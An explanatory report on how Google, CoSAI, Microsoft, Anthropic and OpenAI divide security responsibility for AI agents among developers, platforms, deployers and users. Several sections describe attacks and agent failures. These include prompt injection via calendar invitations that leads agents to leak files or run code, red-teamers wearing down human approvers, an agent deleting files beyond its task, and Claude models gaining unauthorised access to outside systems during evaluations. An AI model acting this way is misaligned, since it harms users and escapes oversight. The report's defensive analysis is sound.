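Google has contributed parts of its framework to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project in which companies and security experts write shared guidance. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) has eight roles, compared with two in Google's map. Its reviewers include employees of Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, but CoSAI cautions that the framework does not necessarily reflect its members' views. The framework is therefore better evidence of how the industry's discussion has developed than of Google's own position.

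CoSAI's model provider corresponds to Google's model creator. CoSAI divides much of the model consumer's work between an application developer and the companies that provide the agent platform, the cloud platform and the service that runs the model. It also gives roles to data providers and an organisation's own governance staff. CoSAI says users, whom Google left outside its scheme, should follow the usage policies, report problems and limit the data they enter.

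For prompt injection, Google gives creators and consumers the same three controls. CoSAI separates their tasks, using the case of an attack that makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model provider answers for how susceptible the model is to such attacks, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for keeping customers' systems isolated from each other, which limits the damage.
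- The application developer answers for filters, checks on input and limits on which data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having a plan for incidents.

CoSAI calls for exactly one accountable party for each activity. Its tables use a common management distinction between the accountable party, which answers for a task, and the responsible party, which does it. CoSAI sometimes places more on the model provider than Google does. When an application developer fine-tunes a model, for instance, CoSAI makes the developer responsible but keeps the model provider accountable, whereas Google's *SAIF Map* treats that developer as a creator.

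CoSAI also assigns accountability according to an agent's autonomy, which it grades from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, where a human starts every action, the user or the user's organisation is mainly accountable. At levels 2 and 3, where a human approves plans or watches the agent work, accountability moves to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, where humans handle only exceptions or review the work afterwards, the application developer shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform, which is an exception to the rule of one accountable party. The model provider is not listed at any level, but it remains accountable for the model's own safety systems.

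CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), a summary for general readers, applies the scheme to an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning. The application developer sets guardrails on what the agent can agree to, and the financial firm sets the business rules and decides when a human must step in. CoSAI gives the model provider no task in this example, even though an error in the model's reasoning could lead the agent to accept bad terms.

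CoSAI's focus on security may partly explain that gap, since CoSAI places safety and hallucinations outside its scope. The same document includes a sample prompt that an organisation can give a language model to work out who owns five of the risks in Google's framework. The five include prompt injection but not rogue actions. CoSAI leaves the consequences for a party that neglects its work to contracts, regulation and internal policy.

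### When agents pass work to other agents

An agent may also hand part of its task to another agent, possibly one run by a different company. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) discuss what should happen to responsibility in that case. In their account, the delegator divides up the task, but also transfers authority and responsibility and has to settle who is accountable for the result. The delegator and the recipient can each be a human or an AI system.

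Suppose the scheduling assistant asks a travel-booking agent to rebook a trip, and that agent asks a third to make the payment. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current systems tend to carry out any request that does not break a clear rule. Borrowing a term from research on human organisations, they call this range of unquestioned requests the "zone of indifference". A small misunderstanding about the trip can pass down the chain without any agent questioning it. It may then be unclear who was morally or legally at fault, and Tomašev and colleagues say that existing frameworks lack satisfactory ways to settle liability.

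Many of the proposed remedies apply before an agent hands over a task. The agent should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely, and should otherwise split the task until that is possible. A contract then sets performance requirements, how they will be checked and automatic penalties for a breach. It should also protect the party that takes on the work, for example by compensating it if the delegator cancels. The two sides agree in advance on the second agent's role, its limits and how it will report progress.

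While the work is under way, agents should also keep records that let people trace both successes and failures. When a request is permitted but ambiguous, an agent should challenge it or ask a human to check. For irreversible actions, such as financial trades, Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks", a term that suggests barriers to passing liability further along the chain.

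These proposals assign duties to positions in a chain, and a company, a person or software can hold any position. Shavit and colleagues would not accept software as the accountable party. If the third agent pays for the wrong flight, such a contract could show which agent broke its terms, but the customer would still need to know whether to claim against the company that runs that agent, the company that trained its model or the firm that sold the scheduling assistant.

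Tomašev and colleagues also accept that contracts and checks can add more overhead than a small task justifies. They would let agents skip the full procedure for short, predictable tasks with low stakes. But a misunderstanding can pass through several such tasks before it reaches one that matters, and the records would then be weakest for the steps where it began.

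## How does Microsoft divide the work between itself and its customers?

Microsoft assigns duties mainly by what the customer has bought, a method it takes from its cloud business, whereas Google's risk map assigns them by the kind of company that can perform them.

A company that runs its own computers has to secure everything itself, from the building to the data. Under the shared responsibility model, a cloud provider takes over some of that work from customers who rent computing from it. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, an online lesson, distinguishes three types of service:

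- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS).** The provider secures the building, the network hardware and the machines. The customer looks after the operating system, its applications and its data.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS).** The provider also looks after the operating system and the environment in which programs run. The customer writes and secures its own application.
- **Software as a service (SaaS).** The provider runs a finished application. The customer controls who uses it, what data it holds and how it is set up.

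Microsoft's version for AI keeps these types of service and divides an AI product into three layers. The "AI platform" is the model, the machines it runs on and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The "AI application" is the product around the model, including its plugins and data connections. "AI usage" covers what people in the customer's organisation do with the product. These layers roughly match the work of what OpenAI calls the model developer, the deployer and the user, except that hosting a model belongs to the platform layer regardless of who trained it.

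The table below follows an e-book, Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust*, and the longer lists of duties in Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*.

| Layer | Own model on rented machines (IaaS) | Azure's AI platform (PaaS) | Finished Copilot product (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI platform:** training, tuning and hosting the model, and filtering what goes in and out | Customer, on machines that Microsoft secures | Microsoft hosts and filters; both have a part in design and tuning | Microsoft |
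| **AI application:** design, plugins, connections to data, safety checks | Customer | Customer, with tools from Microsoft | Microsoft, with some settings left to the customer |
| **AI usage:** staff training, access rights, data rules, review of output | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The middle column, PaaS, is the least clear. The overview says that Microsoft shares responsibility with the customer for designing, tuning and integrating models, but also that customers "own the design and implementation of AI models and applications" under both IaaS and PaaS. Perhaps Microsoft means that the customer is responsible for its own choices, such as which model to use and how to fine-tune it, while Microsoft is responsible for what it supplied. But if a firm fine-tunes a model on Azure and the model then starts skipping questions it used to ask, the overview doesn't settle whether Microsoft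 or the firm has to fix that.

### One task under all three types of service

If a firm wants its scheduling assistant to read calendars but never the salary file, the firm's share of the work depends on the type of service it chose.

With a finished Copilot product, the customer firm decides what each employee has permission to see, and Microsoft limits Copilot to the data its user can see. This stops employees from using Copilot to get around the firm's access rules, but it doesn't help if those rules are too loose. If everyone in the company can open the salary file, Copilot can open it for any of them, and it may find the file even if nobody would have come across it by browsing.

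The firm therefore has to check its own permissions. *Secure and Govern AI and Agents with Microsoft Agent 365* (Ke and Jahnke, 2026), a slide presentation by two Microsoft employees, describes how. Administrators first search for internal sites with very large audiences, sensitive content or no owner. They temporarily hide the riskiest sites from Copilot and ask each site's owner to review who has access, down to single files. Once the permissions are right, the administrators lift the block. Several of the tools for this require particular licences, so what a firm can do partly depends on its subscription.

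If the firm builds the assistant on Azure, its own programmers have to write the limit into the product. Microsoft's security guide for Azure tells customers to give people and software only the access they need. An agent should have its own identity and use short-lived tokens, which are digital passes that cover only certain functions. Microsoft supplies the identity system, but the firm decides what each token allows. Liberty, a programmer, describes the same split in *Ensuring Agent Safety in AI Development*, a summary of Microsoft's advice on its Agent Framework. The framework supplies the building blocks, and the application's developers are responsible for securing the flow of data.

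If the firm runs its own model on rented machines, it is responsible for all of that work and is also the model developer. It chooses the training data, and if that data includes the salary file, the model may repeat parts of the file whatever permissions the assistant has. Microsoft secures the machines.

On its main page about the AI shared responsibility model, Microsoft advises customers to "configure before customize". It recommends starting with finished products, moving to Azure's AI services if those don't meet a specific need, and building custom models only with deep expertise in data science, security, privacy and ethics. The advice leads customers towards Microsoft's own assistants, but it makes sense for a firm with no security staff, which would otherwise take on the application layer as well. Customers who follow it still have all the duties in the usage layer.

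### What the customer always keeps

For every type of cloud service, Microsoft leaves customers responsible for their own data, accounts, access management and the devices their staff use. For AI, customers also write usage policies, train staff, make sure that people review the output, and work out which laws apply. Microsoft's product terms include a similar split for Copilot.

Most of this work belongs with the customer because only the customer has the necessary information, such as which of its files are confidential and who left the company last week.

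That argument works less well for prompt injection. The same cloud page makes Microsoft responsible for "platform-level safeguards" but says customers remain accountable for "mitigating prompt injection risks", and it doesn't distinguish between types of service. The online lesson tells customers to address such attacks through input validation, access controls and monitoring. A firm that builds on Azure can do all three, but one that buys a finished Copilot product can do little beyond restricting access and watching for odd behaviour. It has little opportunity to validate input because Microsoft runs the software between an incoming email and the model.

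Microsoft's overview makes the company responsible for the safety systems in Copilot and mentions Prompt Shield, its tool against jailbreaks. The documents suggest that for a finished product, Microsoft tries to stop the attack and the customer limits what a successful attack can reach. That division would be sensible, but the word "accountable" on the cloud page gives the customer more responsibility than that.

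### Where agents fit

Microsoft's main page on AI shared responsibility doesn't mention agents, but parts of it apply to them. For instance, Microsoft calls for an application safety system that inspects exchanges with plugins, data connectors and other AI applications. It also calls for more accountability from users because they have so much influence over a system's output. But the page doesn't cover approval steps, how to undo an action, or what happens when one agent passes work to another. If the scheduling assistant cancels the wrong meeting, the page offers only general guidance on who should have prevented the mistake.

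Microsoft's security guide for Azure refers customers to a separate "AI agent shared responsibility model" for autonomous agents, so the position described above is incomplete. The guide itself says customers should keep track of agents' identities, run regular simulated attacks, and require human approval for high-risk operations, such as sending data outside the organisation or changing a system's configuration. Google's 2025 paper similarly limits which operations need human approval.

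Microsoft's note on Foundry Agent Service, a managed service on which customers build agents, is vaguer about who should act. Microsoft writes that systems "should be designed to allow users to incorporate human oversight", but doesn't specify in that sentence who should design them. Since customers design the agents, they are probably responsible for building the approval step.

Microsoft also commented when NIST asked about the security of agents in early 2026. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists it among the many organisations that want NIST to add supplements for agents to its existing frameworks, such as its catalogue of security controls, rather than create a separate one. This position concerns the form of the guidance and is compatible with almost any division of duties between Microsoft and its customers.

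### Who should prevent the failures that Microsoft found

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a list of ways agents fail. It published a second version in June 2026. Both versions include remedies, addressed mostly to people who build or defend agents.

The first version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, groups its general remedies into seven areas. Most are decisions for the agent's developers, meaning those who build the system around the model. These developers should give every agent a unique identifier, control what can write to its memory, restrict its tools and surroundings, and keep logs that reveal failures in time. The remedy for prompt injection is for "defenders" to limit trust in outside data and help the model tell data from instructions. The paper treats users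 mainly as people the developers must serve, for example by giving them enough information for informed consent.

Bryan and colleagues give no separate task to the company that trained the model. Their list of failures excludes those that an agent inherits from its model, unless the agent's design adds something new to them. This keeps the list focused, but readers cannot tell from it how much Microsoft expects of model developers.

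When Microsoft announced the first version, the company explained how three groups of professionals should use it; end users were not among the intended readers. Engineers should consult it while designing an agent. Security and safety staff should use it to probe a system before launch and to plan how to detect attacks. Governance and risk staff can use it as an overview of what can go wrong.

The second version adds seven failure modes after a year of tests on working agents. In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the team gives four tasks to anyone who operates or defends an agent:

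- List every component the agent relies on, including plugins, prompt templates and the descriptions of its tools.
- Give agents credentials that other software can verify, so that no agent gains powers just by claiming a role.
- Test for the seven new failure modes.
- Examine the approval step as a security control.

Builders should ask whether each failure on the list could happen in their system. The team warns that checks on components and on agents' identities are hard to add later, so engineers should include them from the start.

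The team's advice on approval steps shows most clearly that it places the burden on the system's design. Its testers got past human approval more consistently than any other protection, sometimes by tiring people out with requests. The team recommends that the system split a compound action into its parts and describe each part from the actual tool call, since the agent's own description may mislead. The system should also require more approval for actions that are harder to reverse and raise an alarm if requests become unusually frequent. OpenAI, by contrast, asks users to check each confirmation carefully, in addition to taking its own measures.

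However, the team doesn't adjust these tasks to the type of service. A firm that built its own agent can rewrite the approval screen. A firm that bought a finished Copilot product also "operates" it in the ordinary sense, but Microsoft wrote that product's approval screen and would have to make any changes.

### The maker, the administrator and the user

The customer's share of the work is divided further in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little or no code. An employee can describe an agent in ordinary language and connect it to company data and other services. The tool's *Application Card* says its intended customers include people without deep coding expertise, and Aisha Hasan, a product manager at Microsoft, refers to users with "little to no technical background". The "maker" of the scheduling assistant may therefore be an office manager who does some of the deployer's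 work and then uses the agent herself.

An agent's maker chooses which colleagues can use it, whether they must sign in, what it can do and whose privileges it uses. Microsoft (2026) describes ten common mistakes in these choices, such as sharing an agent too widely or giving it more privileges than it needs. It says these mistakes often begin as small, well-intentioned choices and rarely look dangerous until somebody abuses them. It addresses its advice to the customer's security staff and gives them ready-made searches for finding badly configured agents. So Microsoft expects the maker to choose safe settings and the security team to find unsafe ones.

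Administrators have the longest list of duties. Microsoft advises organisations to record every agent's owner, purpose, platform and access to data in a single register. A small organisation can do this by hand at first, while a larger one can use Agent 365, a product for monitoring and controlling a company's agents, which includes such a register. According to Ke and Jahnke, an agent made in Copilot Studio or Microsoft's Foundry platform receives an identity automatically. Agents made elsewhere can be added through a software kit.

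Security staff then decide which resources an agent can reach, set policies that block or redact sensitive data, and investigate alerts. The amount of work varies a lot. In its task list for administrators, Microsoft rates turning on network protection for Copilot Studio agents as low effort, since this takes one setting for each environment or group of environments. It rates moving existing automated accounts to agent identities as high effort, because staff must register each account again, reassign its permissions and check the services that depend on it.

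Ordinary users have fewer duties, and most of these come through their employers. Microsoft's overview holds the customer responsible for training users and making sure someone reviews the AI's output, but it doesn't specify how closely an individual should check an agent's work. Microsoft's acceptable use policy does restrict users directly in one respect, by forbidding customers to deliberately bypass safety filters.

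Microsoft's IT department divides the work in a similar way for the company's employees. *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* says that the tools for making agents should contain enough guidance and limits to make the agents "essentially self-governing". This isn't yet feasible for all agents, it adds, so IT staff review the riskier ones and train employees to avoid adding risk by accident. Microsoft still needs reviewers even though it makes the tools and can change them, so a customer that uses the same tools has at least as much reason to employ reviewers.

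According to SoftwareOne (2026), a reseller of business software, Agent 365 supplies monitoring, policy enforcement and an audit trail. The customer configures these, decides what agents may do and "owns the outcomes" of what they do under human authority. SoftwareOne finds this division reasonable but warns customers against treating it as settled. This summary is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own statements because it comes from a reseller. It also goes further than the table of layers, which assigns tasks but not responsibility for losses that occur even when everyone has done their tasks.

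### Products built on other companies' models

In a filing to NIST, Microsoft (2024) called itself "a developer, deployer, and user of AI systems". It trains some models itself, including the MAI image generators. But Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, runs on models that OpenAI trained. For that product, Microsoft is what OpenAI calls a deployer and Google calls a model consumer. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, reports that Microsoft's revised internal rules for responsible AI treat models, platform services and applications separately.

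The table divides duties between only two parties, so its Copilot column assigns Microsoft everything the customer doesn't do, including the governance of training data. But OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier, collected and prepared that data, and Microsoft's overview reports that OpenAI keeps high standards for anonymizing it. The CoSAI framework treats the model provider and the platform provider as separate parties.

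The simpler table helps customers because a firm that buys Copilot deals with one company about the whole product and doesn't need to work out whether a fault lies in the model or in Microsoft's software. But Microsoft cannot fix every fault it has taken responsibility for. The safety measures it lists for models include standing instructions, abuse detection, and retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to base its answer on. A company can apply all of these to a model that somebody else trained. Microsoft also mentions fine-tuning, but OpenAI did the original training.

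The difference matters more on Azure, because customers choose among models. The Azure security guide tells them to use only approved models and to test each one against attacks before deployment. A customer may therefore test a model that neither it nor Microsoft trained. If the model fails, the customer can reject it or build defences around it, but only the developer can retrain it. The table does not list that developer separately.

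Suppose the office manager's assistant uses an OpenAI model and wrongly cancels the meeting with the important client. The administrator could have prevented this by withholding permission to cancel anything, but under OpenAI's white paper the model developer would also bear some responsibility. Under Microsoft's scheme, the customer would have to report the model's mistake to Microsoft, which would have to raise it with OpenAI.

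## How does Anthropic divide the work across the parts of an agent?

Anthropic starts from the agent, which it divides into the model and three other parts, whereas most of the duties of Microsoft's customers depend on the type of service they bought. Anthropic set out this scheme in 2026, after two earlier texts about the builder's work and Anthropic's own work.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, advises firms that build on its models to use the simplest design that works, which may mean not building an agent at all. Many tasks need only a "workflow", where ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at set points. A firm could build much of the scheduling assistant this way, with one call to read the request, a fixed search for free times and another call to write the invitation. This product would never cancel a client's meeting, because none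 of its steps allows that. Agents suit tasks whose steps nobody can predict, but they cost more and their errors can compound. The document therefore recommends that firms test agents extensively in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they cannot affect real systems, and add suitable guardrails.

Anthropic also tells builders to put as much care into an agent's tools as into its prompts. When its own staff built a coding agent, the model made mistakes with file paths relative to the current folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped. A firm that builds on someone else's model can make this kind of repair itself, so it makes sense to assign that work to the builder.

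*Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, covers Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic says it aims to keep humans in control, make agents' behaviour transparent, align agents with human values and expectations, protect privacy, and secure agents' interactions with other systems.

Most of Anthropic's examples are controls that it builds and other people operate. Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, can stop the agent at any time, follow its plan on a to-do list and decide which routine actions it may take without asking. A company's administrators can choose which outside services its staff may connect.

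Alignment, by contrast, depends largely on training. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is asked to organise a user's files but also deletes apparent duplicates and rebuilds the folders. The company wrote that transparency and control would be "particularly important" until it had a reliable way to measure how well an agent's values match people's. Users have more to watch for until the developer solves this problem.

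Anthropic has since taken over part of that watching. In 2025, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, on several plans, a separate AI classifier would by default review actions in place of the user and block those it classified as unsafe. Users can still switch back, and Anthropic recommends that they review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

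### The four layers

In its March filing with NIST, Anthropic (2026) treats security as a property of the whole agent and divides the agent into four layers. It does not name an owner for each layer, so the third column of the table below gives the party that usually controls that layer.

| Layer | What it covers | Who usually controls it | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The trained system, including how it reasons and behaves | Model developer | Training it to ask when unsure, show a plan and flag actions that are hard to undo |
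| **Tools** | Services the agent can use, such as email or a calendar | Outside firms make many of them; the deployer or user connects them | Few tools, each with a narrow reach |
| **Harness** | Software that gives the model instructions, passes on its tool calls and runs it in a loop | Deployer | Logs and automatic monitoring |
| **Execution environment** | The machine or container where the agent runs, with the files and networks it can reach | Deployer, user or the user's employer | A sandbox, and limits on outgoing data |

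In "Trustworthy agents in practice", Anthropic illustrates the layers with an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The model reads the receipts and plans the steps. The harness may include instructions to flag anything over $100, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. The agent uses expense software as a tool to file the claim. The environment determines whether the agent can open the company's shared drive to look up the limit on hotel bills. On a personal phone, the same agent would have access to different data, and the stakes would be different.

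Anthropic's main claim in the filing is that the harness and execution environment, not the model, determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. Suppose hidden text in an invitation makes the scheduling assistant look for confidential files to send to a stranger. If the assistant can reach only one calendar and one approved mail server, the attacker gets little. If it runs on the office manager's laptop with access to all her files and passwords, the same mistake could expose the whole company. Anthropic says deployers often check how well a model resists prompt injection without checking what a successful attack could reach.

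This argument is strong for attacks, and OpenAI likewise advises builders to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. It is weaker for harm that an agent does within permissions it needs, a problem Anthropic itself raises in the filing. The scheduling assistant must be able to cancel meetings, so a sandbox will not stop it from cancelling the one with the important client. An approval step might, but without one the outcome depends on the model's judgement. The environment limits how much damage is possible, while the model affects how often damage occurs and how close it comes to that limit.

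Better training would not remove the need for the deployer's work either. Anthropic points out that whether an action matters often depends on circumstances the model cannot see, such as how important a client is to the firm.

### What Anthropic asks of developers, deployers and government

Anthropic wants model developers to build agents that recognise and manage risk during a task, so that safety does not depend on a human reviewing every step. It expects developers to make models more robust against attacks, but it doesn't expect any model to resist all of them. It also describes releasing products in stages. It first released Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, to about a thousand subscribers, and used what it learned from them to design safeguards before giving access to all paying users.

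Anthropic also says developers should identify their agents to the websites those agents visit, a job Shavit thought probably belonged to the deployer. It makes this conditional, warning that developers will have a reason to hide what their agents are if identification mainly makes it easier for intermediaries to block agents or charge them by default.

For deployers, Anthropic lists established security practices:

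- run the agent in a sandbox
- give it only the access it needs
- check what goes in and out
- watch for unusual behaviour
- keep logs that would help an investigation

The amount of protection should depend on what the agent can access. A coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an agent that can change live systems.

Anthropic mainly wants government to help with measurement. It asks NIST to develop shared terms for agents' failures, support tests that resemble real use, and collect data on incidents and on which controls work. It opposes detailed technical mandates because agents differ so much and change so quickly that any requirement could be too narrow or too broad to be useful. However, it accepts that regulation could include expectations about measurement "where appropriate".

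Anthropic is most doubtful about standards for the product layer, which includes controls, such as permission screens, that depend on a particular product and its users. It suggests that NIST concentrate on evaluation, measurement and definitions at the model layer, where the same tests can apply to many products. Anthropic says that if NIST does work on products, NIST should be able to keep up with them and have a clear idea of what product standards would add.

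Anthropic holds that the harness and environment determine how bad a failure becomes, yet it advises more caution about standards for products than for models. Deployers and users manage many of the controls around the model, so they would have the least shared guidance for the work that matters most in limiting damage. Anthropic also has an interest in keeping product standards light, because it sells products as well as models.

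There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's position, since a rule written for today's permission screens could force companies to keep a design that users already ignore. Anthropic also wants NIST to describe secure default settings for tool makers and a reasonable vetting process for marketplaces, both of which concern the parts around the model. But tests and descriptions do not set a minimum that deployers must meet.

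Deployers' incentives partly determine whether they would do the work without a minimum, and Anthropic describes those incentives in two ways. It writes that market incentives broadly favour security, since large companies and regulated industries demand it before they buy. Later in the filing, it writes that the market for agents' tools rewards "shipping fast and connecting broadly". Both may be true, because a bank can insist on security checks that a small firm would not know to ask for. In that case, the market protects the small firm's customers less well.

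Anthropic's April post addresses a wider audience and is more direct about shared responsibility. Anthropic writes that security against prompt injection depends on "choices made by every party involved". It calls for common benchmarks, published evidence and open standards, but adds that none of these "replace the work that model developers have to do". It does not define how much of this work would be enough, and it notes that no independent body verifies companies' own tests of resistance to prompt injection.

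### One product, several divisions of work

An agent's layers do not map one-to-one onto the parties involved. In Claude Code, Anthropic trains the model and writes the harness, but the environment may belong to someone else. Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code describes three arrangements.

| Where the agent runs | Who supplies the environment | Who limits its reach |
|---|---|---|
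| The user's own computer | User or employer | User or employer, with controls that Anthropic supplies |
| Anthropic's cloud | Anthropic | Anthropic, with network settings that the customer can change |
| The customer's own infrastructure | Customer's organisation | Customer's organisation |

On Anthropic's cloud, each session runs on a separate virtual machine with limited network access, and Anthropic keeps the user's main GitHub credentials outside that machine. On the user's own computer, the agent can access whatever the user's account can, unless somebody restricts the agent.

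Users who run Claude Code locally need some technical knowledge to restrict it properly. In manual mode, where the user approves actions, Claude Code asks for permission before its file tools access anything outside the folder where it started. However, a command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The user has to turn on sandboxing to set a firm limit.

A complete allocation needs to list both the layers and who is responsible for each, and it has to change when the agent moves to another machine. The same person has much more to do on a laptop than in Anthropic's cloud, which a single list of duties for "the user" would not capture. A list of layers alone shows that the environment needs a limit, but not who should set it.

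Anthropic comes closest to dividing the work across the parts of an agent in its *Security model*, a guide for customers who use its Managed Agents service but run the agent's tools in their own sandboxes. Like Microsoft, Anthropic calls this a shared responsibility model. Anthropic secures the parts it runs, such as the work queue and the separation between customers. The customer secures the sandbox, controls outgoing traffic, protects the access keys, and decides how long to keep logs.

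The guide also lists three things Anthropic cannot do for these customers: tell for certain that someone has stolen a key, inspect the customer's sandbox, or keep tools inside it separate from each other. These limits follow from the customer's decision to run the sandbox, so the division is fair to a firm that understands what it has taken on.

Some of the customer's work is easy to miss. A customer can attach a stored memory to an agent as "read-only", which protects the original, but commands the agent runs can still alter the local copy. The agent may then rely on the altered version later in the same session. To prevent this, the customer has to disable the agent's command tool and withhold any custom tool that can write to the sandbox.

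In one area, Anthropic goes beyond advice and sets conditions for environments it does not supply. After incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber evaluations, it set rules for partners who run such evaluations with their own harnesses or sandboxes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the agent should by default run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, connected only to the model. Anthropic follows the same rules itself but does not apply them to customers who use models with its safeguards. It set the rules for evaluations because it considers evaluations unusually likely to lead to such unauthorised access.

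### The directory of connectors

Outside companies make many of an agent's tools. A connector links Claude to one of their services, such as a calendar or a payment system, usually through the MCP standard. In the filing, Anthropic argues that the market for these tools can stay open and still be safe if trusted parties select and review what goes into it. Anthropic maintains a directory of connectors for this purpose and advises people to try anything not listed there in a sandbox before giving it access to real data.

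The directory is a duty that Anthropic has taken on for its customers, few of whom could test a connector themselves. How much work it does depends on the label that Anthropic gives each connector:

- **Verified.** Anthropic has tested the connector's tools for quality and compatibility, and the connector met its directory policy at the time.
- **Community.** An outside developer built the connector. Anthropic has screened it but has not reviewed it in depth.
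- **Custom.** The user added the connector, and Anthropic has not reviewed it.

Anthropic has narrowed what it promises about verified connectors. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described them as reviewed "for quality and security", but the current version warns that verification "isn't a security audit". Only the wording may have changed, since Anthropic had already told Claude Code users in September 2025 that it did not audit any MCP servers, the programs behind connectors. Still, a customer who read the earlier description could reasonably have expected more security vetting.

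Anthropic's rules for the directory also differ in how much they commit the company to do. In its April 2026 directory policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it reviews submissions for safety and security, both initially and on a continuing basis. In the terms that tool makers accept, however, Anthropic reserves the right to test their software but says it is not obliged to monitor it. Customers therefore get some screening but no firm commitment that Anthropic will notice when a connector becomes dangerous.

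A new connector normally enters the directory with the Community label after an automatic scan. If it seems highly useful to Claude users, Anthropic may then choose it for a closer review, in which staff try out each tool. This uses reviewers' time well, but usefulness is a poor guide to risk. A rarely used connector to a company's bank account could do more harm than a popular one that reads weather forecasts. Anthropic also explains that Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a chat, so it may recommend one that nobody has reviewed in depth. Before users connect a Community connector, they see a reminder that it may not have had this review.

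Anthropic requires tool makers to maintain their connectors' security, respond promptly to problems and mark which tools only read data and which can destroy it. An agent can use these marks to decide when to pause. In finance, law, medicine and insurance, Anthropic also forbids connectors that allow irreversible actions without the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic does some of the prevention itself but passes much of the liability to tool makers, who have to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their software.

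### What is left to the person who connects a tool

On Anthropic's plans for teams and larger organisations, an owner or another authorised member adds a connector from the directory, and other members then sign in to it with their own accounts. The organisation therefore decides whether to trust the connector before each member decides whether to use it.

Anthropic gives people the same advice for every connector built by someone else, whatever its label: connect only to developers they trust, read the permissions the connector requests, stay alert to prompt injection and watch for unexpected changes in how its tools behave. Anthropic does not review connectors outside the directory.

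Watching for changes is the hardest part. A tool that runs on its maker's servers can change after approval, and Anthropic concedes in the filing that the agent cannot detect this. The office manager who connected the tool probably can't either, until something goes wrong. A tool installed on her own computer is safer in this respect because it stays at a version that somebody can inspect.

LayerX, a security firm, reported that a calendar event with hidden instructions could let an attacker run code on a computer through Claude's desktop extensions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic replied that the flaw fell outside its threat model because users choose which local tools to run and grant them permissions. In TechRepublic's *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability*, LayerX's Roy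 Paz objected that AI companies don't see themselves as responsible for their users' security. He called for a shared responsibility model that makes clear who secures each layer.

Anthropic has a point that it does not choose which tools a user combines. But a user who installs a calendar extension and one that runs commands may not realise that text from the first can trigger the second. Anthropic wrote the application that connects the extensions and, according to TechRepublic, distributed them through its own marketplace.

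OX, another security firm, made a broader complaint about MCP itself. According to SecurityWeek, OX wants Anthropic to fix what it considers a design flaw in the standard, instead of leaving the work to everyone who builds on it. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, Tom's Hardware reports. Yet OX was asking for the kind of fix Anthropic describes in its April post, which defends open protocols partly because they let companies design security into shared infrastructure once instead of patching each deployment separately.

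MCP also has no clear place among the four layers. It connects the harness to the tools. A deployer can add protections around it but cannot change the standard for everyone else. Anthropic created MCP and gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, so Anthropic can no longer change the standard on its own.

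## What do the contracts and usage policies make deployers and users answer for?

A firm that builds a scheduling assistant on another company's model must first accept that company's terms. These terms turn some of the precautions recommended in the companies' guidance into obligations. They also cover liability, which the security guidance mostly omits, and limit how much the customer can recover for a loss.

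OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for businesses, one for individuals, and further rules that apply to both:

- **Businesses.** Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* covers its API and its plans for teams and larger organisations. The version in force in May 2026 dated from 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page from a service that tracks changes to such documents. OpenAI's Services Agreement, as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded it in the same month, dated from 1 December 2025.
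- **Individuals.** Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) on 1 January 2026.
- **Both.** The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. OpenAI updated OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) a day later, and these prevail if they conflict with its other agreements.

The contract that applies depends on the customer's plan. Anthropic's consumer terms cover people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms cover those who use it through a team plan or the API. Two programmers working on the same files could therefore have different rights if Claude Code deleted those files.

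### Responsibility for an agent's actions

Individuals who use Claude accept responsibility for "all Actions", which Anthropic defines as things the service does on their behalf, such as operating software or processing data. They acknowledge that an action may contain errors or have results they did not intend, and that they should not rely on an action without checking it independently. European users are also responsible for all actions under the terms Anthropic issues through its Irish company.

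Users can check an answer before they rely on it, but an action has often taken effect before they have anything to check. The office manager may not find out that the assistant cancelled the meeting until after the client has received the notice.

OpenAI's terms include a section specifically for agents, covering what the company calls "dots" and "related agentic features". Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give these agents, and OpenAI makes users responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf. Users must also oversee the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. If an agent buys something, the user is responsible for the transaction. The user must give the agent appropriate guidance on purchases, monitor the account and promptly report errors to the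 bank or payment provider.

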